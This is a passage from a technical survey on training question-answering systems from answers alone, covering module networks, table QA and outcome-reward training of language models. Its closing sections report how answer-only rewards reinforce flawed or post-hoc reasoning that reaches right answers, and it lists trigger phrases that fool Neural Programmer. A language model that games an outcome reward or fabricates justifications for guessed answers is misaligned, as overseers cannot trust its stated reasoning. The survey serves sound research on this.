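| Hu and colleagues, search only | None | 69.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, copying the expert | All training questions | 78.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, copying, then search | All training questions | 83.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 18,000 | 95.4% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 700,000 | 96.9% |

The two groups used different modules and image features, so comparisons within each group are more informative than comparisons between them. Johnson and colleagues' system did almost as well with 18,000 programs as with 700,000, although the 18,000 covered at most 4% of the different programs in CLEVR.

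These labels specify which modules to use and in what order, but the modules still learn their behaviour from answers, and Hu and colleagues placed no restrictions on it. In one of their examples, a `find` module for a "metallic red thing" also picked up the word "right" from elsewhere in the question. They suggest that it was searching mainly in the left half of the image because a later step would look to the right of whatever it found. This could help with the answer, but it isn't what `find` is supposed to do.

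Johnson and colleagues inspected which parts of an image influenced the answer, and found that these changed as expected when they replaced one module with another, such as "purple" with "blue". They concluded that the modules perform their intended functions. Another of their experiments gives reason to doubt this. When they trained the system on scenes where cylinders could be red but cubes could not, then swapped the two shapes' colours for the test, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 73.7%. As they point out, if a system never sees a red cube, training does not require it to learn that "red" refers to a colour and not a shape.

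### Modules that read a paragraph

DROP's questions require counting and sorting as well as arithmetic, mostly on texts about football games and historical events. Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, designed modules for about 21,800 of its questions. For "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?", the program is `relocate(find-max-num(filter(find)))`:

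1. `find` marks the mentions of field goals in the paragraph.
2. `filter` keeps those from the second quarter.
3. `find-max-num` links each one to its length and selects the longest.
4. `relocate` moves from that field goal to the player who kicked it.

Other modules find dates, count events, compare two numbers or subtract one date from another. All of them pass on probabilities instead of definite choices, so that training can adjust the whole chain at once. `find-max-num`, for example, calculates how likely each number is to be the largest of three random draws from its input:

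P(*N*<sub>*j*</sub> is the largest) = P(*x* ≤ *N*<sub>*j*</sub>)³ − P(*x* ≤ *N*<sub>*j*−1</sub>)³

Here the numbers *N*<sub>1</sub>, *N*<sub>2</sub> and so on are sorted from smallest to largest. Suppose a paragraph mentions five field goals of different lengths and `find` correctly assigns each a probability of 0.2. `find-max-num` then assigns the longest a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. If `find` instead puts all its probability on the longest field goal, `find-max-num` assigns it a probability of 1. Training on answers therefore favours a `find` that assigns no probability to the other four.

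Gupta and colleagues describe a similar bias in questions about the shortest goal, where the answer gives no feedback about the lengths of the others. Errors can also spread between the parser and the modules. If the parser omits a step, training pushes the remaining modules to produce the right answer without it, and the altered modules then give the parser misleading feedback about later programs. They added three kinds of help:

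- Handwritten patterns supplied programs for 2,000 questions, or 10% of the training set.
- For 1,000 of these, patterns also supplied the numbers or dates that a module should find. For a question about the longest touchdown, they took the number nearest to each mention of "touchdown".
- An extra loss encouraged modules to look for related information close by, without using any labels.

For the module that links words to numbers, the extra loss is:

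*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log Σ<sub>*j* near *i*</sub> *A*<sub>*ij*</sub>

*A*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the probability of linking word *i* to number *j*, and the inner sum covers only numbers within ten words of word *i*. The loss is low when most of the probability is on numbers in that window, wherever in the window they are. Similar losses apply to dates and to `relocate`.

This preference for nearby numbers, dates and phrases made the largest measured difference. Without it, the F1 of a version built on a small recurrent network fell from 73.1 to 57.3, and a version built on BERT failed to train. Removing the labels for module outputs lowered F1 by only 1.3 points for the recurrent version and 1.1 for the BERT version. The full BERT version scored 77.4, slightly above the 76.5 of MTMSN, a strong network without modules, but on counting it scored 55.7 against MTMSN's 61.6. A count is weak feedback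 because it doesn't show which things `find` should have selected.

The modules covered only part of DROP. When Gupta and colleagues added support for addition and subtraction and trained on the whole dataset, their model scored 65.4, compared with 72.8 for MTMSN. If no combination of modules can express the right reasoning, training still pushes them toward the answer, which makes them worse at their intended operations. Table questions that have no correct program harm a semantic parser's training in much the same way.

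### Scoring each module

These DROP results measure only answers. Subramanian and colleagues also checked the intermediate steps, using a measure they call *module-wise faithfulness*. Annotators marked what each module in a correct program should output, and the researchers ran that program and compared the modules' actual outputs with the annotations. Using the correct program kept the parser's mistakes out of the score.

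One of their two datasets was NLVR2, which pairs a sentence with two photographs and asks whether the sentence is true. Unlike the original NLVR, it doesn't supply a list of objects. Standard software proposes 36 boxes per image, and each module gives every box a probability. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the things that each module should select. A module selects a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5, and that box matches a drawn box if their overlap is more than half of the area they cover together. The F1 score combines the share of selected boxes that match with the share of drawn boxes that the module found. The proposed boxes miss some objects, so the highest possible score is 0.89.

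| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, the underlying network without modules | 71.7% | |
| Flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum of probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph count, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph count, modules trained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph count with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible count module receives the image features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it can do work meant for `find` and `filter`. In one example, `find` assigned meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet the count module produced the correct number, three.

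The simplest alternative adds up the probabilities. It has no parameters to learn, so the only way to improve the count is to improve the modules before it. But it counts overlapping boxes twice, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object. The graph count corrects for overlaps and uncertain boxes with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to image features.

Another problem was that in LXMERT, as in BERT, the representation of a word also reflects the words around it. In "red car", the representation of "car" may include the colour, so `find[car]` can select just the red cars and make the filter unnecessary. One version of `find[llamas]` selected no llamas, although the image contained some. Subramanian and colleagues suspect that it was selecting only llamas that were eating, because the sentence mentioned eating. When they hid the other words from the module,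 it selected the llamas.

Finally, they trained `find` and `filter` on a separate dataset that labels the objects in each image. Even with this training and hidden context, 0.47 is far below 0.89, partly because the matching rule is strict. When they counted a selected box as wrong only if it overlapped no drawn box, the first module network scored 0.25 and the last 0.62. Rare objects remained difficult, with an average score of 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

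For DROP, annotators marked the phrases that each module should select in 215 questions. The score for one module is:

*I* = −Σ<sub>*s*</sub> log *p*(*s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the total probability that the module gives to the words of a correct phrase *s*. Lower scores are better. If there are two touchdowns and `find` gives each a probability of 0.5, the score is 1.39. If it gives one 0.98 and the other 0.02, the score is 3.93. The measure therefore penalises a `find` that selects only the longest touchdown.

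| Version | Answer F1 | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No program labels, with a direct-answer module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No program labels, without that module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Programs for 4,000 questions | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Programs and labels for module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The direct-answer module can extract an answer from the paragraph without any intermediate steps. It helps with questions that the other modules can't handle, but when the parser uses it, the other modules get no training. Training on labelled programs improved the answers but didn't make the modules faithful.

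Subramanian and colleagues also removed the modules for sorting and comparison. Without `find-max-num`, the program for the longest touchdown is just `find[touchdown]`, so `find` has to select the longest one by itself. The faithfulness score was 8.4, worse than the 6.5 of the version with labelled outputs.

In these experiments, removing a flexible part of the network made it more faithful but less accurate. Replacing the flexible count with a sum lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, and removing the direct-answer module lowered it by 2.7. Those parts had been compensating for weaknesses elsewhere in the network. Labels for intermediate steps improved faithfulness without lowering accuracy, but someone has to supply them or write rules that generate them.

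### Pairing related questions

A cheaper source of information is another question that needs the same step. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both begin with `find[field goal]`, so its output should be the same for both. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, added a loss that penalises any difference:

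*L* = KL(*p*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>2</sub>) + KL(*p*<sub>2</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>1</sub>)

*p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the shared step assigns to the paragraph's words for each question. This loss compares what the modules select when they run, whereas the consistency reward for NLVR parsers compared the symbols in the programs of related sentences.

The second question in a pair needs no answer, so Gupta and colleagues could create these questions themselves. They found 7,018 pairs among the existing questions, used templates to write partners such as "What were the field goals?" for 10,882 questions, and generated 2,632 more questions with a language model. All the original training questions already had programs.

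With all three sources, the answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5, and the faithfulness score, where lower is better, improved from 46.3 to 13.0. These faithfulness scores are on a different scale from the 2020 ones. Templates were the most useful single source, with an F1 of 72.3.

Agreement alone can still be wrong, because two questions can share the same mistake. For a question about the longest field goal, `find` could select only that field goal and do the same for its partner, "What were the field goals?" A question about the shortest field goal in the same paragraph has the same partner, which can't agree with both unless `find` returns something broader. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that ask for a maximum, a minimum or a count:

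| Types of question given partners | F1 on counting | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Maximum and minimum | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Maximum and count | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 58.8 | 25.9 |

When only maximum and count questions were paired, `find` remained almost as unfaithful as before. Pairing all three question types removed most of the ways `find` could make the same wrong selection for both questions in a pair.

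### New combinations of familiar steps

Modules are attractive partly because a step learned in one program should work in another. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on DROP by supplying the correct programs, training on questions that ask for a maximum or a "greater than" comparison, and testing on minimum and "less than" questions. The network scored 32.3 without labels for module outputs and 78.3 with them. This is probably because, without labels, `find` can learn to select only the longest field goal, which leaves `find-min-num` no shorter one to choose.

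On NLVR2, by contrast, the more faithful networks did no better on longer programs, programs with more filters, or programs that combined two kinds of module never seen together in training. The least faithful network tended to do best. Even the most faithful network got only about half the maximum faithfulness score, so its modules may have been too unreliable to reuse.

Paired training helped on both of Gupta and colleagues' tests of new program structures. F1 rose from 29.5 to 47.2 on complicated arithmetic, and from 55.6 to 62.3 on questions that filter events before picking the largest or smallest. Given the correct programs, the paired network reached 54.7 and 71.5, so some of the remaining errors came from the parser. The test sets were small, and the paired network's lead over MTMSN (44.1 and 59.3) could be due to chance, except when it was given the correct programs.

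The parser was also the weak point when Johnson and colleagues trained on short CLEVR questions and tested on long ones. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 55.3%, below the 64.3% of a network without modules, because the parser tended to write programs that were too short. Training the parser on long questions too, using only their answers and leaving the modules unchanged, raised accuracy on long questions to 77.8%. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) found that adjusting how much of the network is modular, especially in the part that first processes the image, also substantially improved results on new combinations.

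### Visual programs written by language models

In newer systems such as VisProg and ViperGPT, a language model writes the program and pretrained vision models carry out the steps. The vision models can already detect objects or answer simple questions, so they don't have to learn these steps from the final answers. But the program can still be spurious. In *ViUniT*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that when such systems answered benchmark questions correctly, the program was wrong 33% of the time. They propose visual unit tests to catch and repair such programs.

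*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports very few wrong programs in an error analysis of VisProg on 100 examples from each of three datasets. Most errors came from the vision models. In one case, the program correctly queried whether a laptop was made of plastic, but the vision model wrongly returned "no". The two findings may be compatible, because an analysis of wrong answers would miss wrong programs that return the right answer.

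Whether the programs are correct also depends on the language model that writes them. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) ran ViperGPT with the weaker CodeLlama-13B, which wrote a logically wrong program for an addition task, and accuracy fell to almost 0%. A wrong program is much easier to notice on addition than on yes-or-no questions.

Other systems choose image operations as they reason, such as cropping a photograph to look closely at one object. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two of these systems, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large images. They counted a correct answer as faithful if GPT-4o judged that at least one crop contained an object the question asked about. Only 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's were faithful. These models can often guess the answer from the wording of the options.

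Hou and colleagues then trained their own model, CodeV, with a reward for useful crops as well as for right answers. Its rate of faithful crops was roughly 1.3 to 2 times that of the other models that used such tools. Its average accuracy was 54.2% on reasoning tests and 69.7% on perception tests, compared with 51.2% and 67.5% when training rewarded only answers. The faithfulness test closely resembled the extra reward, although it used a different judge.

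A model may crop an image to the right object and still not use the crop to reach its answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that models that mix images into their reasoning largely ignore the visual information. It also found that this information is often insufficient to support the answer and sometimes irrelevant.

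## Answering from tables without a program

A neural module network still follows a program, though its modules learn what each step does. Other systems learn from the same questions and answers without using a discrete program during training, and some never use one. They don't need to search for programs because gradient descent can adjust the whole system at once.

### Blending the operations

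*Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) kept a list of handwritten operations, such as counting rows, but replaced the choice between them with a weighted mixture. At each step, a network gives a probability to every operation and every column. The system applies all the operations to all the columns and adds up the results, weighted by these probabilities. It was nearly always right on artificial tables and questions.

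*Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and colleagues, 2016) adapted the system to WikiTableQuestions, with 15 operations and four steps. Suppose someone asks how many 1st place finishes the athletics table contains, and the label is 2. One step gives a probability of 0.6 to `select`, which marks the two rows that contain "1st", and 0.4 to `reset`, which marks all five rows. Mixing the two gives the two winning rows a weight of 1 and the other three a weight of 0.4, so the count is 2 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.2. Raising the probability of `select` to 0.7 lowers the count to 2.9, which is closer to the label, so training raises that probability.

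After training, the system uses only the most probable operation and column at each step, which gives an ordinary program. A single model answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly, and a combination of 15 models answered 37.7%, compared with 37.1% for Pasupat and Liang's 2015 parser. The model failed to learn when it was trained with REINFORCE using discrete choices instead of the mixture, probably because it almost never found a program that earned a reward.

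The mixture did not prevent spurious programs. For "who was the next appointed director after lee p. brown?", the model selected the rows that matched the name, moved to the next row and then took the last one. Neelakantan and colleagues point out that this works only if the name matches a single entry.

### Changing words that should not matter

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, examined which words led Neural Programmer to choose each operation. They used *integrated gradients*, a method that gives word *i* this share of the credit:

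IG<sub>*i*</sub> = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x′*<sub>*i*</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub> dα

Here *F* is the probability of the choice, *x* is the question as a list of numbers, and *x′* is an empty question. The integral follows *F* as the input changes gradually from the empty question to the real one, and the shares add up to the total change in *F*.

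Many of the words with large shares had little to do with the meaning. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation that moves to the next row. The word "not" often triggered `next`, `last` or a minimum. Mudrakarta and colleagues used these triggers to write phrases that leave a question's meaning unchanged, and tested the trained model on the altered questions:

| Change | Accuracy |
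|---|---|
| None | 33.5% |
| "please answer" at the start | 32.3% |
| "in not a lot of words" at the start | 20.6% |
| "in not a lot of words" at the end | 10.0% |
| Four trigger phrases combined | 3.3% |
| Common words such as "at" and "the" removed | 28.5% |
| Same questions, altered tables | 23% |

The 28.5% figure is closer to ordinary use, because many people leave out small words when they type a search, while few would add "in not a lot of words" to a question.

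The altered tables came from Pasupat and Liang's method. Neural Programmer did worse on them partly because it relied on the order of the rows. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", it left out the last row and took the first of the rest, which works if the table lists nations from most gold medals to fewest. It tended to leave out the last row of medal tables, many of which end with a row of totals. The model still produced a program when given an empty question, and on average 36.9% of the operations it chose for real questions matched the ones in that program.

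Mudrakarta and colleagues also note that Krishnamurthy and colleagues' 2017 parser gained 7% in accuracy from training with altered tables. Pasupat and Liang had measured only how many spurious programs such tables remove, so the gain is evidence that the tables also help a parser learn.

### Selecting cells

Herzig, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *TAPAS*, reduced the program to a set of cells and at most one operation. Their system works as follows:

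1. It writes the table out as a sequence of words after the question. Each word carries a tag for its row and column, and numbers and dates also carry their rank within the column.
2. A version of BERT, which the researchers had first trained to fill in hidden words in 6.2 million Wikipedia tables and the text around them, processes the sequence.
3. The network picks a column and gives each cell in it a probability.
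4. It also gives probabilities to `COUNT`, `SUM`, `AVERAGE` and no operation.
5. To answer a question, the system takes the cells with a probability above 0.5 and applies the most probable operation.

If the labelled answer is a piece of text in the table, training teaches the network to select its cell and apply no operation. If the answer is a number that isn't in the table, nothing shows which cells or operation produced it. A search would find too many possibilities. For an answer of 5, counting any five cells works, and a column of 20 cells contains 15,504 different sets of five. TAPAS instead computes an *expected answer* and trains the network to bring it closer to the label:

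*s* = Σ<sub>*op*</sub> *p*(*op*) · result(*op*)

The sum covers the three operations, with their probabilities scaled to add up to 1. `COUNT` adds up the cells' probabilities, `SUM` adds up the cells' values weighted by those probabilities, and `AVERAGE` divides the `SUM` result by the `COUNT` result.

One of Herzig and colleagues' examples asks for the average time as champion of the top two wrestlers in a table, who held the title for 3,749 and 3,103 days. The answer is 3,426. If the network selects the right two cells, `AVERAGE` gives 3,426, `SUM` gives 6,852 and `COUNT` gives 2. A network that puts all its probability on `AVERAGE` matches the label, but one that splits it equally between `SUM` and `COUNT` has an expected answer of 3,427. Training would barely correct this split, although the finished system has to choose one operation and would return 6,852 or 2. On questions about three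 or more wrestlers, the same split would give the wrong expected answer, because half the sum is no longer the average.

### When the answer is also in a cell

Another question about the same table asks how many champions had only one reign. The answer, 2, comes from counting two names, but 2 also appears in the table as one wrestler's rank and another's number of reigns. When someone asks how many reigns Harley Race had, the answer is 7, and the system should read it from the cell. A label that contains only a number does not show whether the system should count or read a cell.

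Neural Programmer calculates how far each interpretation is from the label and trains mainly on the closer one. TAPAS chooses using its own current predictions. If the probability it assigns to "no operation" is above a threshold, it trains on selecting the cell, and otherwise on the calculation. As Herzig and colleagues point out, this follows hard EM, so it can also reinforce an early mistake. They left out training questions whose answers matched several cells, which removed some of the ambiguity.

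A system can easily get the right number from the wrong place. In one experiment, a version of TAPAS that could only select cells still answered 28.2% of WikiSQL's counting questions correctly, compared with 66.5% for the version with operations. Nearly all of these counts are 0 or 1, and both numbers often appear in a column that just numbers the rows.

Herzig and colleagues also checked 200 of the full system's predictions on WikiTableQuestions. When the system reached a correct answer by applying an operation to cells, it had selected the right cells 96% of the time. This is encouraging, but the figure is probably based on fewer than 100 answers, and it excludes answers that the system read directly from a cell. For those, the selected cell is the answer, so it doesn't show how the network chose it.

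### Imitating a query engine

*TAPEX* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removed even the operations. It takes a question and a table and writes the answer word by word. It is based on the language model BART, which reached only 38.0% on WikiTableQuestions when trained on the questions and answers alone.

They therefore added an earlier stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate a program that runs SQL queries. They took query templates from SQUALL, filled them with columns and values from about 1,500 tables, and ran the resulting queries. The model received each query with its table and learned to output the result. Once it had seen up to five million such examples, they trained it on real questions, and it reached 57.5%.

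TAPEX doesn't write programs, but its training depended on the expert-written queries in SQUALL, so the gain doesn't show that questions and answers alone are enough for training.

The table compares these systems with some of the parsers described earlier. Apart from TAPEX's synthetic queries, all of them learned from answers.

| System | Output | Pretrained network | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
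|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasupat and Liang's 2015 parser | Program | No | 37.1% | |
| Neural Programmer | Program | No | 34.2% | |
| MAPOX with MeRL | Program | No | 44.1% | 74.8% |
| Parser with no-overlap rule | Program | No | 44.5% | 79.3% |
| Hard EM | Program | BERT | | 83.9% |
| TAPAS | Cells and an operation | BERT | 42.6% | 83.6% |
| TAPAS, first trained on another dataset | Cells and an operation | BERT | 48.8% | |
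| BART | Answer | BART | 38.0% | 85.8% |
| TAPEX | Answer | BART | 57.5% | 89.5% |

Pretraining explains much of the improvement. With BERT, the program-writing parser scored almost the same as TAPAS on WikiSQL. The parser reached 87.2% when it could also run its candidate queries and use the results to choose among them, which requires a program. The scores for TAPAS, BART and TAPEX use a corrected set of WikiSQL answers because about 2% of the official ones were wrong. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little. On WikiTableQuestions, the parser that Shi and colleagues trained on queries written by experts had reached 54.1%, between TAPAS and TAPEX.

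### Reading the table or writing code

Current language models can answer questions about a table without special training, either by reading the table or by writing code to run on it. *TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) compared these approaches using three models, Qwen2.5-72B, LLaMA3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average accuracy on WikiTableQuestions, on a set of its longer tables, and on questions about much larger tables from BIRD. Table sizes are in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

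| Approach | WikiTableQuestions (about 840 tokens) | Longer tables (about 3,800) | BIRD tables (about 5.7 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole table | 75.2% | 41.0% | Too large |
| Cut the table down, then read it | 73.8% | 61.3% | Too large |
| Write SQL | 64.6% | 59.5% | 70.4% |
| TableRoute | 78.8% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

TableRoute chooses one of the three approaches for each question, based on the size of the table and the operations the question needs. It also matches phrases in the question to columns and values before answering, and this step accounts for 2.5 to 4.9 points of its accuracy.

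With GPT-5-mini, TableRoute reached 82.5% on WikiTableQuestions, while a method that reads the table row by row reached 81.7%. Stronger models were available by then, so these figures do not show the best accuracy possible. *TABQAWORLD* (2026), a system that can read a table as an image or as text, reports 91% on the WikiTableQuestions items with the smallest tables. Researchers now often test on BIRD instead of WikiSQL.

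SQL probably did poorly on the short tables partly because some WikiTableQuestions questions are hard to express in it, as Shi and colleagues' experts found. Table cells on web pages also mix numbers with other text, so *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) has to remove thousands separators and clean up special characters before its code runs.

A controlled experiment measured the effect of messy tables directly. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, took clean tables and rewrote some of the columns as sentences in a single column of free text. The questions and facts stayed the same:

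| System | Clean tables | Partly rewritten as text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 45.4% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering directly | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| Language model writing SQL | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| XiYan, a more elaborate SQL system | 69.6% | 24.1% |
| Weaver, which combines SQL and direct reading | 62.2% | 57.7% |

SQL did better than direct answering on the clean tables here, the opposite of the result on WikiTableQuestions. Just over half of the questions came from BIRD, where every question has a SQL query, so SQL could express those questions.

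Direct answering also gets worse as tables grow, even when the whole table fits into the model's input. *RUST-BENCH* (2025) found that performance declined steadily between 10,000 and 85,000 tokens for three models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 24.27 points between small and large tables when it answered directly, but by only 1.06 points when it wrote SQL with examples chosen to suit each question. The paper reports a similar pattern between original and altered data.

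A model that writes SQL needs only a description of the columns and perhaps a few sample values, so the number of rows hardly matters. *OpenTableRAG* (2026) used SQL on a company's working tables and answered over 60% of questions correctly on the larger half, where tables had more than about 151,000 rows. Selecting the relevant parts of a table can also work at this scale. In a small test of 72 questions on two tables with more than 100,000 rows, *TableRouter* (2026) scored between 47% and 61% with three different models, compared with 26% to 33% for the best alternatives.

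Programs have advantages besides handling large tables. The computer does the arithmetic, so a language model doesn't have to add up a column correctly. *MRT at IberLEF-2025 PRESTA Task* (2025) argues that someone who doubts the answer can read the code and find the faulty step. They can also run the same code again when the data change. Direct answering works better when a question is hard to translate into code, or when a fact is in a sentence instead of its own column. Systems such as Weaver and TableRoute try to get the benefits of both approaches. Weaver scored about seven points below the SQL systems on clean tables but did best when part of the data was free text. TableRoute beat each single approach at all three table sizes.

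### Accidental success without a program

On the athletics table, a system that outputs only "Thailand" is right whether it found the last win, picked the row with the longest time or reproduced the result from earlier training text. Training on the answer strengthens whichever internal computation produced it. The system can therefore learn that "last" means "longest", and there is no program in which anyone could find the mistake.

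Altered tables can still reveal such mistakes. *Training Table Question Answering via SQL Query Decomposition* (2024) tested TAPEX on tables after shuffling each column separately, and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 43.4%. Some of the drop may occur because shuffling creates combinations of values that no real table would contain. Neural Programmer lost about as many points on Pasupat and Liang's tables. Researchers could see that it had used the operation `first` for a question about the most gold medals, but TAPEX produces no operations to inspect.

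The lack of a program also limits how training can address the problem. Without one, training can't count the words that a program leaves out or try to reconstruct the question from it. The system can still learn from more tables, but it needs the right answers for them. TAPEX's synthetic stage gets these answers by running a known query, so a shortcut that works on one table will often fail on another. When the model then trains on WikiTableQuestions, it has only one table and one answer for each question.

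A model can write code that has the wrong meaning. Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers about tables too large for a model to read, and attributed 52% of them to misreading the question or the table, such as using the wrong column. If such a mistake happens to give the right answer, the score won't show it, but someone who reads the code can see, for example, that a query about the last win sorts by the wrong column, `Time`.

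## Outcome rewards in training language models

Developers now train language models with much the same signal that Clarke and colleagues gave their parser in 2010. The model writes a SQL query or a page of reasoning, and it earns a reward of 1 if the result matches a label and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Its parts correspond closely to those of a parser trained on answers:

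| Semantic parsing | Text-to-SQL | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | Question about a database | Problem |
| Latent program | SQL query | Chain of reasoning |
| Denotation | Result of the query | Final answer |
| Reward | 1 if the result matches the expert's | 1 if the answer matches the label |
| Spurious program | Query that is right only on this database | Flawed reasoning with the right answer |

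The middle column describes ordinary semantic parsing with a much larger network. The training data usually include an expert's query, but the reward is based only on comparing the results.

Written reasoning differs from a program because nothing executes it, so a model's answer need not follow from the steps it wrote. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the term "spurious reasoning" for both logically flawed steps and steps that played no part in producing the answer. For instance, a model could guess the answer and then write a plausible justification. Neural module networks had a similar weakness when they could bypass their modules.

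Pretraining makes the search much easier. Guu and colleagues' parser initially had no preference for sensible tokens, so short spurious programs started with a higher probability than longer correct ones. A pretrained model's first attempts are often reasonable. Many answers are also hard to guess. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, while a program unrelated to an NLVR sentence matches the label about half the time. But a pretrained model may have memorized the answer, in which case it can be correct despite faulty reasoning, however many answers are possible.

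### Keeping the reasoning that worked

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, on its own successful reasoning. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, and have it write a *rationale* (its reasoning) and an answer for each training question.
2. If the answer is wrong, give the model the right answer as a hint and ask for a new rationale.
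3. Keep the rationales that led to the right answer, and remove any hints from the questions.
4. Train the original model on these rationales, and use the result for the next round.

This is close to Clarke and colleagues' Aggressive algorithm, which also treated each successful program as if an expert had written it. Zelikman and colleagues describe the rationale *r* as a latent variable between the question *x* and the answer *y*:

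*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

Without the hints, the method approximates policy gradient with a binary reward. In a semantic parser, the probability of an answer given a program is always 0 or 1, because running the program determines the answer. In a language model, the probability of an answer given a rationale can also fall between 0 and 1, and it can be high even if the rationale is nonsense.

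On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the trained model answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 10.7% and 5.8%.

The method assumes that rationales with right answers are better than those with wrong ones. This is reasonable for adding long numbers, where a mistake in the working usually makes the sum wrong. But CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so a random guess is right 20% of the time, and picking the choice most similar in meaning to the question is right about 30% of the time. Some of the rationales that led to right answers only stated that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen answer has it. Still, for questions answered correctly both with and without this training, crowd workers were 30% more likely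 to rank the trained model's rationales higher.

Sampling GPT-J's attempts more randomly produced more right answers from wrong reasoning. On addition problems, the steps it wrote became meaningless and learning stalled. Random choices had helped Guu and colleagues' parser find programs its search would otherwise have missed, but GPT-J consistently learned less from more random samples than from its most probable attempts. Zelikman and colleagues found no way to filter out bad rationales and expected yes-or-no questions to be especially difficult.

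### Feedback on answers and on steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often checking only answers lets wrong reasoning through. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K in two main ways, using either final answers alone, as in STaR, or solutions written by people, which show every step. Annotators then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each trained model for wrong steps.

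The model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a *reward model*, a second network that scores solutions. An *outcome* reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is right, while a *process* reward model learns from people's judgements of individual steps.

| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
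|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to almost the same number of wrong answers but quite different amounts of flawed reasoning. The last column is imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough. Some of the mistakes were minor. In one solution, the arithmetic was right but a sentence had a man "going out" six face masks a day.

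The outcome reward model's scores matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a good step is easier than working out the answer. When they used the model's scores as the reward, instead of checking the final answer, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

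They warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer in school mathematics. They cite Goldman and colleagues' work on NLVR as a contrasting case. Training a reward model on true-or-false labels would mean labelling many bad programs as successes.

### When training favours sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers also improves reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. GRPO, the form of policy gradient described earlier, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group and divides by the standard deviation σ. The average push towards sound reasoning then exceeds the average push towards flawed reasoning by:

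(α − β) / σ

If α, the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, is greater than β, the chance that a flawed attempt does, training makes sound reasoning more likely on average. But a flawed attempt that gets the right answer still earns the full reward. Suppose 20% of attempts are sound, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. Out of 100 attempts, 18 sound ones and 8 flawed ones get the right answer, so 31% of the rewards go to flawed reasoning. If the question were true-or-false and β were 0.5, that share would be 69%.

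The condition can also fail for a particular mistake. If a flawed method nearly always gives the correct answer on the training problems, training barely favors a sound method over it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this could reinforce biases from pretraining.

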